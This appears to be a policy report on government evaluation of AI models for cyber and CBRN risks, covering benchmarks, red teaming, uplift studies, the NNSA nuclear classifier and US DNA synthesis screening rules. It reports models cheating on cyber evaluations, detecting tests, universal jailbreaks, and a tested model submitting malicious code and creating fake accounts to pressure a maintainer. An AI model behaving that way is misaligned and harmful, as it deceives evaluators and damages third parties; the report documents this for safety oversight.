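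Models can also score too high by cheating. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that reaches the answer by a shortcut the designers overlooked has not shown the skill they meant to test, so testers have to read the records of what it did as well as count its successes.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used both kinds of cyber test to estimate how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. It put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, matched Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on narrow tasks but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on ranges. UK AISI considers the range results weaker evidence because it has fewer ranges. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*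 (2026) separately placed the model's cyber ability level with Opus 4.6, which makes the four-month estimate more credible.

The gap is roughly how long defenders have to prepare before anyone can use a model with a given level of capability without being monitored, and can remove its safeguards.

### Expert red teaming

Capability tests often run with safeguards off to find the most harmful things a model can do. Red teams test the safeguards by looking for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its refusals. They especially look for universal jailbreaks, which work on many forbidden requests. The usual measure is how long skilled testers take to find one, compared with earlier models.

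Safeguards were improving by that measure in 2025, but UK AISI's testers could still bypass them in every system they examined, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In February 2026 the institute described an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. This is a problem for a measure based on the time experts need, because a program may quickly break a model that would take a person many hours.

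A red team can show that a safeguard is weak with one successful jailbreak, but showing that it is strong is harder, because a week without success may only mean that the team was small or unlucky. Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, gave a mathematical reason for this in a proof that NIST publicised in June 2026, which shows that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

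The argument extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that a consistent system built on a finite set of axioms cannot prove every truth of arithmetic. If the missing truth is added as an axiom, the larger system still has other truths it cannot prove. Vassilev treats a model's guardrails as a finite set of rules. A developer can add a rule to block a newly found jailbreak, but some other prompt will get past the expanded set.

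The proof shows that such a prompt exists, but not how to find it or that finding it would be easy. Vassilev therefore recommends continual red teaming, regular updates to the guardrails, and plans to limit the damage and recover quickly when the guardrails fail. The aim is to make finding a new jailbreak take more resources than attackers have. This is a reason for standards bodies not to rely on a one-time certification of a model's safeguards. A certificate would be more informative if it stated how much effort the safeguards had withstood and when the developer had to test them again.

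Open-weight models are even harder to protect. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it used for comparison. It also found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, but users who run a model on their own machines can bypass its safeguards. In October 2026, UK AISI tested an alternative on open-weight protein models, which was to remove dangerous material from the training data. It found this effective and selective, but further training might undo it.

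### Controlled uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without a model, then compare the results. The group without the model usually has ordinary internet access, so this method comes closest to measuring what a model adds.

UK AISI found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a feasible plan for recreating a virus, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. The institute's testing included work in a real laboratory. It also found that novices with AI could succeed at hard laboratory tasks, although this does not by itself show that they would have failed without AI.

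The research group Active Site got a less alarming result when it had novices do laboratory work with or without mid-2025 AI models. Its paper, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, reports that the models gave no statistically significant advantage in completing all three core tasks. There were signs of modest help with individual tasks, some of which novices finished sooner or in fewer attempts.

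The two findings are compatible because a model can help much more with writing a workable plan than with carrying it out. Active Site also set a very demanding test, and concluded only that a large effect was unlikely. A smaller effect could still matter if many people tried. Active Site's result applies to models that were well over a year old by the end of 2026.

Results from these studies tend to be out of date, because people need time to learn and do laboratory work while developers keep releasing models. In *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), 16 practitioners described problems at every stage of such studies. Emerging solutions include shared libraries of tasks and records of exactly which version of the test each study used. Neither removes the need, for safety, to have participants work on harmless substitutes.

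### When a score settles the matter

Governments want to base rules on test scores, but this is difficult. Suppose, for example, that a government requires extra safeguards for any model that can solve at least 50% of a certain class of hacking tasks. Testers give a model 40 of these tasks, and it solves 24, or 60%.

The model appears to have crossed the threshold, but the 40 tasks are only a sample, and another 40 would probably have given a different score. The standard error measures this variation. It equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of tasks solved and n is the number of tasks, so here it is √(0.6 × 0.4/40), or about 0.077. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the 60% score, from about 45% to 75%. Because this interval includes the 50% threshold, the test does not establish whether the model has crossed it.

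If the model had solved 240 of 400 tasks, the score would still have been 60%, but the interval would have run from about 55% to 65%, entirely above the threshold. Using ten times as many tasks makes the interval only about a third as wide, and it takes a lot of extra work when each task is a long attack on an imitation network. ExploitBench, with 41 tasks, is about the size of the smaller test. It was the only benchmark used for Kimi K3's overall cyber score, so that score had a wider interval than other models' scores.

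The testers might then repeat the original 40 tasks, giving the same model better software tools and more computing time. If it solves 30, the interval runs from about 62% to 88%, so the small test becomes decisive even though the model hasn't changed.

Repeated attempts can matter even more. Suppose two other models each solve 30% of the tasks on a single try. Model A has a 30% chance at every task, while model B has a 60% chance at half of them and no chance at the rest. If the testers allow five independent tries per task and count a task as solved when any try succeeds, model A scores 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, and crosses the threshold. Model B scores 0.5 × (1 − 0.4⁵), or just under 50%, and does not.

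The number of tries a test should give a model depends on the threat, because an attacker can keep trying if failures go unnoticed but may get only one chance if a failure sets off an alarm.

Government tests differ in the limits they set. UK AISI allowed five attempts at each narrow task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) per attempt. CAISI set a budget of 1 million tokens, weighted by type, on its own set of 285 hacking puzzles. UK AISI has also found that raising the computing limits changes a model's measured ability and how fast the best models seem to improve. A threshold of 50% therefore means little unless the rule also specifies the tasks, tools, attempts and budget.

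### NIST's guidance on testing

NIST AI 800-2 addresses many of these choices. CAISI published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The practices are voluntary and cover three stages: deciding what to measure and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. They are mainly for technical staff at developers, companies that use AI, and outside testing firms. NIST asked readers which practices were already established and which were only emerging, which suggests the field was unsettled. No final version had appeared by early December 2026.

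In a companion document on statistics, AI 800-3, NIST tried using generalised linear mixed models to estimate the uncertainty in benchmark scores. It used results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases the method gave more precise estimates than current techniques, which would help with the borderline scores in the example above.

Automated benchmarks and better statistics cannot show how much risk is acceptable. In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government testing bodies, issued its own practices for automated tests. These practices do not cover how to interpret results, red teaming, or most of the special problems of testing agents (NAAIMES, 2026). NIST had no dedicated guidance for uplift studies until November 2026, when it published a draft, SP 2400-801. Governments had begun citing such studies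 long before then.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys unsolved problems in monitoring AI systems after release, rather than giving instructions. NIST published the final version in March 2026. The report draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. It sorts monitoring into six categories: whether a system still works as intended, stays in service, is clear to its users, resists attack and misuse, obeys the rules, and benefits society at large.

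Testing before release cannot replace monitoring after release, in part because a model may respond differently to the same input and real users do things that testers did not foresee. Some models can also detect a test and may behave differently during it. Participants repeatedly asked for more guidance on monitoring methods, including how to track incidents, and complained that companies shared too little information about incidents. For cyber and CBRN misuse, the largest gap may be open-weight models, because developers cannot monitor their use.

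### Access and containment

The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. CAISI reached agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026. UK AISI has voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

Governments need more than an ordinary customer account to test a model for dangerous capabilities, because refusals can hide what it is able to do. When the two governments compared Kimi K3 with closed American models, they ran the American models with system-level safeguards off, an option the public versions do not offer. Testing an open-weight model requires no special access agreement once its weights are released, but the two governments tested Kimi K3 before that, and the way it was hosted limited them to a selection of their cyber tests.

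Governments that have access to a model may not publish their results. In NIST's list of CAISI news, all the model evaluations from 2025 and 2026 are of Chinese models, with American ones as comparisons. CAISI reportedly halted its public reports during 2026. Britain has published more about American models, including evaluations of GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview.

In July 2026, UK AISI ran a cyber test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and the model's cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, though the institute said no harm resulted. Testers therefore need to isolate a dangerous model from outside systems and monitor it during the test. UK AISI has since changed the security of its testing environment.

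Developers had similar incidents that summer. Taylor lists disclosures that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each hacked other organisations' systems during tests. In October, NIST and CISA, working with NSA, issued ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents (Hale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). The practices are for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards.

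## Nuclear, radiological and chemical risks, 2023 to 2026

Governments publish AI models' scores on hacking and biology, but almost no results on nuclear weapons. The main obstacle to publishing more is the US Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which makes information about designing, making or using nuclear weapons, or about producing special nuclear material, "Restricted Data" unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because no official has to mark it secret first, and even a private citizen's own calculation can be Restricted Data from the moment it exists. Handling it requires a clearance, and passing it on can be a crime.

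A full test of a model needs questions, correct answers and someone who can recognise a dangerous reply. A developer that wrote its own answer key on nuclear weapons design would be producing Restricted Data without permission. NNSA can lawfully write the key but cannot publish it. A company can still test its model on textbook nuclear physics, but the score would be weak evidence of whether the model could help with the classified parts of weapons design.

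Courts have never settled how far the rule applies to information that private people work out for themselves. In 1979 a federal judge temporarily barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, although its author said he had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. The rule might therefore not survive a full challenge, but an AI company has little reason to risk prosecution by testing it.

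### NNSA's tests of Claude

Anthropic and NNSA got around the problem by having people who already had clearances test the model. In April 2024, NNSA began red teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in a top secret environment, six months before Biden's memorandum gave the Energy Department the lead on testing AI models for nuclear risks. Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in such an environment before, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). The pilot was due to run until February 2025 and also covered the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

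Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found, so the public does not know whether either of the tested models gave dangerous help. The company planned to share the findings with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests.

After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began building a classifier as a safeguard, which they announced in August 2025. The classifier is a program that separates conversations with worrying questions about nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy.

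NNSA first gave Anthropic a list of warning signs, written at a classification level that the company's staff were allowed to see, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier. Checking the classifier was harder, because NNSA had to protect its secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' conversations. Anthropic therefore took example prompts from NNSA and generated artificial ones, some worrying and some harmless (more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked whether it had labelled them correctly, Anthropic adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process.

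Anthropic reported that in these tests the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, raised no false alarms and labelled 96.2% of all prompts correctly. Every error was therefore a missed harmful prompt, and since the classifier missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all labels were wrong, about 73% of the prompts were harmful. About a quarter were harmless, or roughly 80 if there were 300 in total. With no false alarms on 80 harmless prompts, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%, at 95% confidence.

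Even a much lower false-positive rate would matter in practice, because few people who ask about nuclear subjects want to build a bomb. If one in 1,000 nuclear conversations were harmful and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the others, then in 100,000 conversations it would flag about 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 999 harmless ones. More than nine in ten of its flags would be false.

The classifier produced some false alarms when Anthropic ran it on a portion of real conversations. When the Middle East was in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about current events. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Anthropic gave no detection or false-alarm rates for real use, so the published percentages apply only to artificial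 prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) reported that the company had used such prompts for both training and testing, which could have made the test easier than real use.

Anthropic offered its approach to competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body it co-founded, and a spokesperson said other companies could easily adopt the tool. No other developer is publicly known to have done so. *AI-Nuclear Workstream*, the Forum's page on nuclear risks, lists no company that uses it.

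The partnership came into doubt in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude without restrictions. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology, with six months to phase it out. An NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic and uses of its technology, but did not say whether the joint testing would continue (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). The classifier runs on Anthropic's systems, so Trump's instruction did not switch it off, but the company would need NNSA's help to update the warning signs as models improve.

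### Homeland Security's report

The Department of Homeland Security tried to give developers more general advice in a report on AI and CBRN weapons, which Executive Order 14110 required. Its Countering Weapons of Mass Destruction Office finished the 24-page report in April 2024, and the department released it on 21 June, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

The office concentrated on chemical and biological weapons. It found that known weaknesses in American rules for chemical and biological research, combined with wider use of AI, could make dangerous results more likely, intended or not. Laboratory access was still an obstacle, but the office warned that "cloud labs", where customers run experiments remotely, could let someone develop parts of a weapon unnoticed, according to Defense One's *DHS details how AI could amplify biological, chemical threats* (2024).

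It also found that AI companies handled these risks differently and had unequal access to experts on chemical and biological threats. The office's head, Mary Ellen Callahan, told FedScoop that the leading developers all wanted to do a good job but were "not quite sure exactly how to do that job."

According to FedScoop's *DHS releases AI chemical safety recommendations, building off voluntary White House pledges*, the office proposed:

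- evaluation standards for language models, with lines of questioning and thresholds for "unacceptably dangerous responses"
- common guidance among federal agencies on what to classify where AI and CBRN risks meet
- criteria for keeping sensitive chemical and biological data out of public databases on which AI could train
- a standard framework for outside testing before a model's release and for reporting hazards afterwards
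- training on CBRN threats for people who test models, provided they pass background checks or hold clearances
- customer checks for high-risk tools and services.

The first two proposals would have helped developers most. Companies could have used an agreed threshold to judge when an answer was too dangerous, and common classification guidance to determine which questions they could safely write down. But the office did not work out either proposal in detail. FedScoop found it unclear what the evaluation standards would involve.

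None of the recommendations was binding. The office planned to pursue them through existing interagency groups and to include AI in its own threat assessments. Seven months after the report's release, Trump revoked the order that had required it. Some of the ideas continued elsewhere. For example, CAISI's voluntary agreements provide for outside testing before release, although the institute had begun negotiating access for other reasons. No public threshold for dangerous answers appears to have followed, nor any common guidance on classification.

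The office no longer exists. The Trump administration proposed dismantling it, and Congress agreed in the department's spending law for fiscal year 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Homeland Security Appropriations* (2026). The Senate Appropriations Committee's explanatory statement on the law, *Division C-Department of Homeland Security Appropriations Act, 2026*, divides about $375 million of the office's work among other parts of the department. The Federal Emergency Management Agency received the largest share, about $217 million. The department's policy office received $33 million to assess CBRN risks, the work closest to the 2024 report, and to plan for detection systems.

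Congress also told the department to appoint a senior civil servant to coordinate the work, and to explain within 90 days how it would keep all of the old office's functions. Coyle (2026), in *DHS CWMD Office to Close*, a post on a chemical security blog, argues that the subject will have much less influence in the department under a civil servant than it had under an assistant secretary. He thinks some of the transfers make sense, such as giving radiation detectors at the border to the border agency. Those transfers help with detecting materials but do little for AI guidance, which depended on a small group that could bring weapons specialists and AI companies together.

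### Chemical risks

Nuclear secrecy law does not cover chemical weapons, and much of the relevant chemistry is in published journals. The same knowledge has ordinary uses in medicine, farming and industry, so a model that refused every request that could relate to weapons would be useless to many chemists.

In October 2024, the U.S. AI Safety Institute asked the public how developers should build and use AI models for chemistry and biology. The request covered specialised tools as well as large general models. NIST's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) lists programs that design proteins or small molecules, programs that simulate experiments, and automated laboratories that run them. The institute asked for concrete examples and existing practices that might help it assess and reduce the risks. The comment period closed on 3 December.

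The field had few settled practices. The Frontier Model Forum (2024), whose members include several of the largest AI developers, described its response as "initial viewpoints" from the early work of its biology group.

Six weeks after the deadline, the institute published the second draft of its misuse guidelines. The draft did not cover the specialised models, although they were a large part of what the institute had asked about. No separate guidance on specialised chemical models appears to have followed, but government testers did get a chemistry benchmark, DualChem, in October 2026.

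The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention. In April 2024, it met experts from IBM, Google DeepMind, Accenture and universities, according to the AiXist Consortium (2025), a coalition of non-governmental organisations. That October, it held a conference on AI in Rabat with the Moroccan government. Participants discussed the misuse of AI, how AI could help the OPCW, and how poorer countries could share the benefits, according to the OPCW (2025).

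In January 2025, a working group of 15 experts began a closer study for the organisation's scientific advisers. They asked what AI makes newly possible, what signs might reveal misuse, and how the OPCW could itself use AI responsibly. Slides from the OPCW (2026) show four subgroups, which covered prediction, synthesis and production; protecting and checking data; combining data; and simulation and training.

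The OPCW published the group's 124-page report, *Artificial Intelligence*, in March 2026. The group's job was to advise the OPCW, not to write a standard for AI developers. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds governments, and its rules apply to companies only through national law. The OPCW could still give governments a shared view of which chemical capabilities matter, which no single country's testing centre can do.

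### Radiological risks

A radiological weapon spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. Biden's memorandum made the Energy Department responsible for testing AI for radiological as well as nuclear risks, and an NNSA official, Wendin Smith, told Axios in 2024 that testing for both was a matter of national security. The Frontier Model Forum also includes radiological threats in its nuclear work.

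No public government benchmark, uplift study, capability threshold or developer guidance appears to deal specifically with radiological misuse. Anthropic describes the NNSA classifier only in terms of nuclear weapons.

Secrecy law explains less of this gap, because hospitals and factories use radioactive sources unrelated to nuclear weapon design. A more likely reason is that getting the material is the hardest part of a radiological attack, so guarding the sources may matter more than limiting a model's answers. But the Forum also worries about attacks on sites that process radioactive material. Testing what a model knows about radiation would not show whether it could help someone plan such an attack or break into a site's computers.

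### How much could be public

The case for secrecy is strongest for nuclear test questions and their answers. A complete answer key would be a guide to building a weapon, and its publication could not be undone. Even the questions alone could show an attacker which problems experts consider most important. A public list of the classifier's warning signs would also help people phrase requests to avoid them. The Frontier Model Forum also warns that publications can draw attention to threats, and it lets experts in the field review its nuclear material before release.

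But secrecy makes safety depend on who has access to the secret information. Anthropic could build its classifier because NNSA chose to work with the company. A small company, a university or a foreign developer may have no such partner, and may not know which answers are dangerous. Callahan's remark that developers did not know how to do the job suggests that good intentions would not have been enough without help. Outsiders also cannot check a company's assurance that its model is safe.

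The government could publish much of a standard, including broad categories of harmful help, how testers should work, what counts as a pass and what a developer must do after a failure, while cleared staff kept the test questions and answers secret. Publishing a passing score of, say, 10% on a secret test would reveal almost nothing about weapons, though only someone with access to the test could apply it. Proposals in late 2026 for a hazard scale modelled on nuclear facilities take a similar approach.

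Chemical weapons control already works partly this way. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists dangerous chemicals in three public schedules, and sites that handle more than certain amounts must declare them and may face inspections. Companies can learn from the schedules which chemicals need attention without learning how to make a weapon. The comparison has limits, since a stock of chemicals is easier to measure than the help an AI model gives. But it shows that governments can publish categories and thresholds even for weapons they have banned.

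NNSA has also shown that it can separate some useful knowledge from its secrets, because it wrote the warning signs for people outside the government. This suggests that NNSA could brief more developers, including those that release open-weight models. Open-weight developers most need a test before release, because they cannot run such a classifier afterwards. NNSA's work with one company does not prove that the same list could be made public, since sharing it with one company is safer than publishing it.

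## Screening of synthetic DNA orders, 2010 to 2026

An AI model can help someone design a virus or a toxin, but someone still has to turn the design into physical DNA. Most laboratories order their DNA from companies that build it chemically from a sequence the customer sends. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a study published by Microsoft, describes synthesis as a key choke point because it turns a digital design into a physical instruction for making a protein.

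Screening DNA orders works whichever AI model the customer used, including open-weight models that no developer can monitor, and it works when the customer used no AI. Suppliers were screening orders long before chatbots existed, so governments had software, industry practice and earlier guidance to build on. This is the main reason DNA screening is the most developed biological standard connected to AI. American policy now sets a minimum sequence length, a period for keeping records and penalties for buying from the wrong supplier. US agencies do not appear to have published even a threshold for what information about pathogens a model may provide to users.

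### How screening works

Policy documents use the term "nucleic acids" for DNA and its close relative RNA, and give their length in nucleotides, or bases, the chemical units they are made of. A "sequence of concern" is a stretch of DNA or RNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin.

The supplier's software compares each order with databases of such sequences. According to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, it compares both the DNA and the protein that the DNA encodes. Two different DNA sequences can produce the same protein because cells read DNA three bases at a time, and several triplets can stand for the same building block of a protein.

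The usual rule is to flag an order if its closest match in a comprehensive database is a known sequence of concern. This reduces false alarms, because dangerous bacteria share many ordinary genes with harmless ones. But according to *Beyond sequence similarity*, tools still flag harmless sequences from regulated organisms, and they can miss a hazardous sequence that does not look much like anything in the database.

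The supplier also checks whether the person and institution placing the order are real and whether the stated purpose is plausible. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to buy part of a dangerous virus's genome, and screening the sequence alone cannot distinguish that laboratory from an impostor.

When screening flags an order, staff examine the match, ask the customer to explain the order, and then fill it, refuse it or report it to the authorities. They also keep records, which could later help investigators connect purchases from several companies.

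### From voluntary guidance to a funding condition

In 2002 scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that a person could obtain a virus without a sample of it. Private organisations responded in the mid-2000s with screening software for companies to use voluntarily, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) recount in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*.

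The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) published the first federal guidance, *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers*, as a draft in November 2009 and in final form in October 2010. The guidance was voluntary and recommended that providers screen orders for double-stranded DNA of at least 200 bases.

HHS issued a broader revision on 13 October 2023, less than three weeks before Biden's order on AI. The revision (Federal Register, 2023) kept the advice to look for sequences from regulated organisms and toxins. It added that screening should expand to cover every sequence known to make an organism more harmful, as knowledge and methods improve. It also advised customers, resellers and makers of benchtop synthesisers, which are machines that print DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Manufacturers were to check both the buyer and the sequences the machine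 was about to make, according to *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, a page from ASPR, the HHS office for emergency preparedness.

Screening guidance was voluntary until Executive Order 14110 directed OSTP to write a framework tied to federal funding. OSTP released the *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* on 29 April 2024. Anyone receiving federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop synthesis machines from suppliers that followed the framework.

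The framework asked suppliers to examine each stretch of 200 bases within an order. The length was to fall to 50 bases on 13 October 2026. According to a compliance guide by the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025), suppliers could choose or write their own software, and were to use NIST's standards, where available, to judge whether it was good enough. The main evidence that a supplier complied was its own statement.

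*Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes a red-team test in which a fictitious organisation with no laboratory ordered fragments of a pandemic influenza virus, and 36 of 38 suppliers shipped them. Those 36 included 12 of the 13 tested members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry body whose members promise to screen orders. The fragments were not a working virus, but customer checks should have stopped many of the orders even if screening software had missed the sequences.

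### The missed deadline

The funding condition took effect on 26 April 2025. On 5 May, Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, which gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework.

Trump's order called for a "commonsense approach" to screening, with verifiable mechanisms and penalties for grant recipients who broke the rules. It also asked for a strategy to extend screening to research without federal funding, and for a legislative proposal where the government lacked the power to do this. The EBRC (2025), a research consortium that brings together industry, universities and government, strongly supported the order's language on screening. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (Weathers, 2025) praised the order for making it harder for bad actors to get genetic material for deadly pathogens. In July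 2025, the White House's AI action plan also called for enforceable screening.

The 90 days ended on 3 August 2025 without a new framework. The Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities* criticised the resulting uncertainty about which standards applied. Laboratories had only just come under the 2024 framework and knew that it would change, but not how. This gave suppliers a reason to put off paying for better software.

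More than a year after the order, it was still unclear whether the framework had a replacement. Senator Ossoff's office (2026) wrote to OSTP that over 400 days had passed and asked for a written answer by 17 July 2026. In July, the Congressional Research Service could not find a replacement. In September, an HHS web page, ASPR's *OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, still carried a notice that an update would follow once the new framework was available.

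OSTP does not appear to have explained the delay publicly. Industry opposition is an unlikely cause, because leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter in June 2026 calling for compulsory screening. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it too, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), a page by one of the letter's organisers. Other work under the order was also slow. The White House did not release its policy on high-risk biological research until July 2026, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

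### The policy of November 2026

The White House issued the *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, numbered NSTM-6, on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline. Under the policy, recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesisers only from "Adherent Suppliers". The same rule applies to their subrecipients, such as a university laboratory paid through another institution's grant.

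To qualify, a supplier must screen every order of 50 bases or more with a tool that NIST has verified. It must also check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Several companies can meet these conditions jointly, according to *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a guide from CITI Program, a company that trains researchers in compliance. For example, a reseller might check customers while the manufacturer arranges the sequence screening.

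The main differences from the 2024 framework are as follows.

| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence that a supplier complies | Mainly the supplier's own statement | NIST verifies the screening tool; the government lists approved suppliers |
| Shortest sequence to screen | 200 bases, falling to 50 in October 2026 | 50 bases |
| Benchtop machines | Conditions on their sale | The machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener has not authorised |
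| Suspicious orders | Suppliers report them | Verified screeners also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities |

NIST is responsible for most of the technical work. It must write the standards for screening and for verifying tools, and maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them. It must also red-team both screeners and suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, an analysis by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit. This is an unusually practical role for an agency that does not regulate. A supplier whose screener fails NIST's tests could lose every customer with a federal grant.

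Accounts differ on which agency keeps the list of approved suppliers. Newsroom America's *CSIS Tech Update Covers White House AI Liability Push* (2026), which summarises a think tank's newsletter, names NIST. CITI Program names HHS, working with the Department of Agriculture. CITI Program's version is more specific and fits better with NTI's account, in which NIST keeps a list of sequences rather than suppliers.

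The penalties apply to the buyer. Compliance affects federal payments under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government, and a buyer who commits a violation can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can count against the whole institution, so universities have a strong reason to control what their laboratories order instead of leaving the choice of supplier to each scientist.

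The requirements take effect in stages over 340 days, ending in October 2027. The 2024 framework would have moved to 50 bases three weeks before the new policy came out, so that change may now be delayed by up to a year.

NIST has a tight timetable. It must finish standards and verify tools early enough for suppliers to adopt them and for laboratories to change their purchasing. Even its accelerated Zero Drafts project needed more than 340 days to produce a full public draft, although for DNA screening the agency can build on several years of earlier work. Its duties are also "subject to the availability of funding". Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but worried that NIST had a lot to do quickly without assured money (Wang 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese article based on a report in the journal *Science*).

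### Private buyers, old machines and short sequences

The policy does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals without federal funding. The White House wants agencies to implement it so as to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI found no mechanism for doing this. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who welcomed the policy as a start, hopes suppliers will extend their checks to every customer. A company that sells to both universities and private firms may well do so, since running two systems is awkward. But a company with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening, and would be the natural choice for someone trying to avoid it.

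A few suppliers with weak screening can matter a great deal, because a buyer can try several companies. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, set goals for 2030 that more than 80% of companies screen orders and customers, and that 90% of suppliers identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose that exactly 80% screened, and that 90% of those would catch a particular order. Then 72% of companies (0.8 × 0.9) would stop it. If a buyer tried three companies at random, the chance that at least one would fill the order would be 1 − 0.72³, or about 63%.

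Reporting a suspicious order to the FBI may stop the buyer before they can try many other suppliers. Monrad and colleagues also want enough secrecy that a malicious buyer cannot easily find out which suppliers are lax. Both measures help even when some companies do not screen, though neither helps much if a buyer already knows of one that doesn't.

Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University objects that the policy applies only to new benchtop machines. Laboratories already have many older ones, which they can keep using without the new controls. The White House encourages manufacturers to offer trade-ins or buy-backs but does not require them. This is a weak answer, because owners would have little reason to give up a working machine unless the offer was generous. The policy is much stricter for new machines, which can work offline only in limited circumstances and under conditions that NIST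 has verified.

Esvelt also worries about sequences shorter than 50 bases, because someone could order many small pieces and join them. Monrad and colleagues agree that, with newer DNA assembly methods, screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself. They are supporting work on shorter fragments and on securing benchtop machines, and say they would stop prioritizing screening if it became much less effective.

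Lowering the 50-base minimum further would make screening harder, because a shorter fragment gives the software less to recognise and is more likely to resemble something harmless. Fifty bases contain at most 16 complete triplets, enough to encode 16 amino acids, compared with 66 for 200 bases. Laboratories also order huge numbers of very short pieces for routine tests, and if each brought a risk of delay, honest researchers would bear most of the burden. The 50-base minimum is a compromise that NIST may have to revisit as tools improve.

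Gronvall objected that people can alter existing DNA without ordering a whole gene, and that the policy applies only in the United States. She considers screening necessary but thinks vaccines and hospital preparedness also need more investment. Esvelt expects much more work for the staff who oversee biosafety at research institutions.

### Testing the screening tools

NIST needs test sequences with agreed answers before it can verify screening software. Otherwise two companies could each advertise a 95% detection rate after testing on sequences of very different difficulty. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset*, by Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, compared screening tools on a common NIST dataset meant to establish a baseline. The team included tool developers and NIST staff. A shared baseline can reveal that a tool misses well-known dangers, but it does not by itself show how the tool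 would handle something new.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes NIST's benchmarks as capability-based and recommends building enforceable rules on them. Capability-based rules specify what a tool must detect and let its maker choose the method. This suits a field in which several companies use different software and may soon need to replace their methods.

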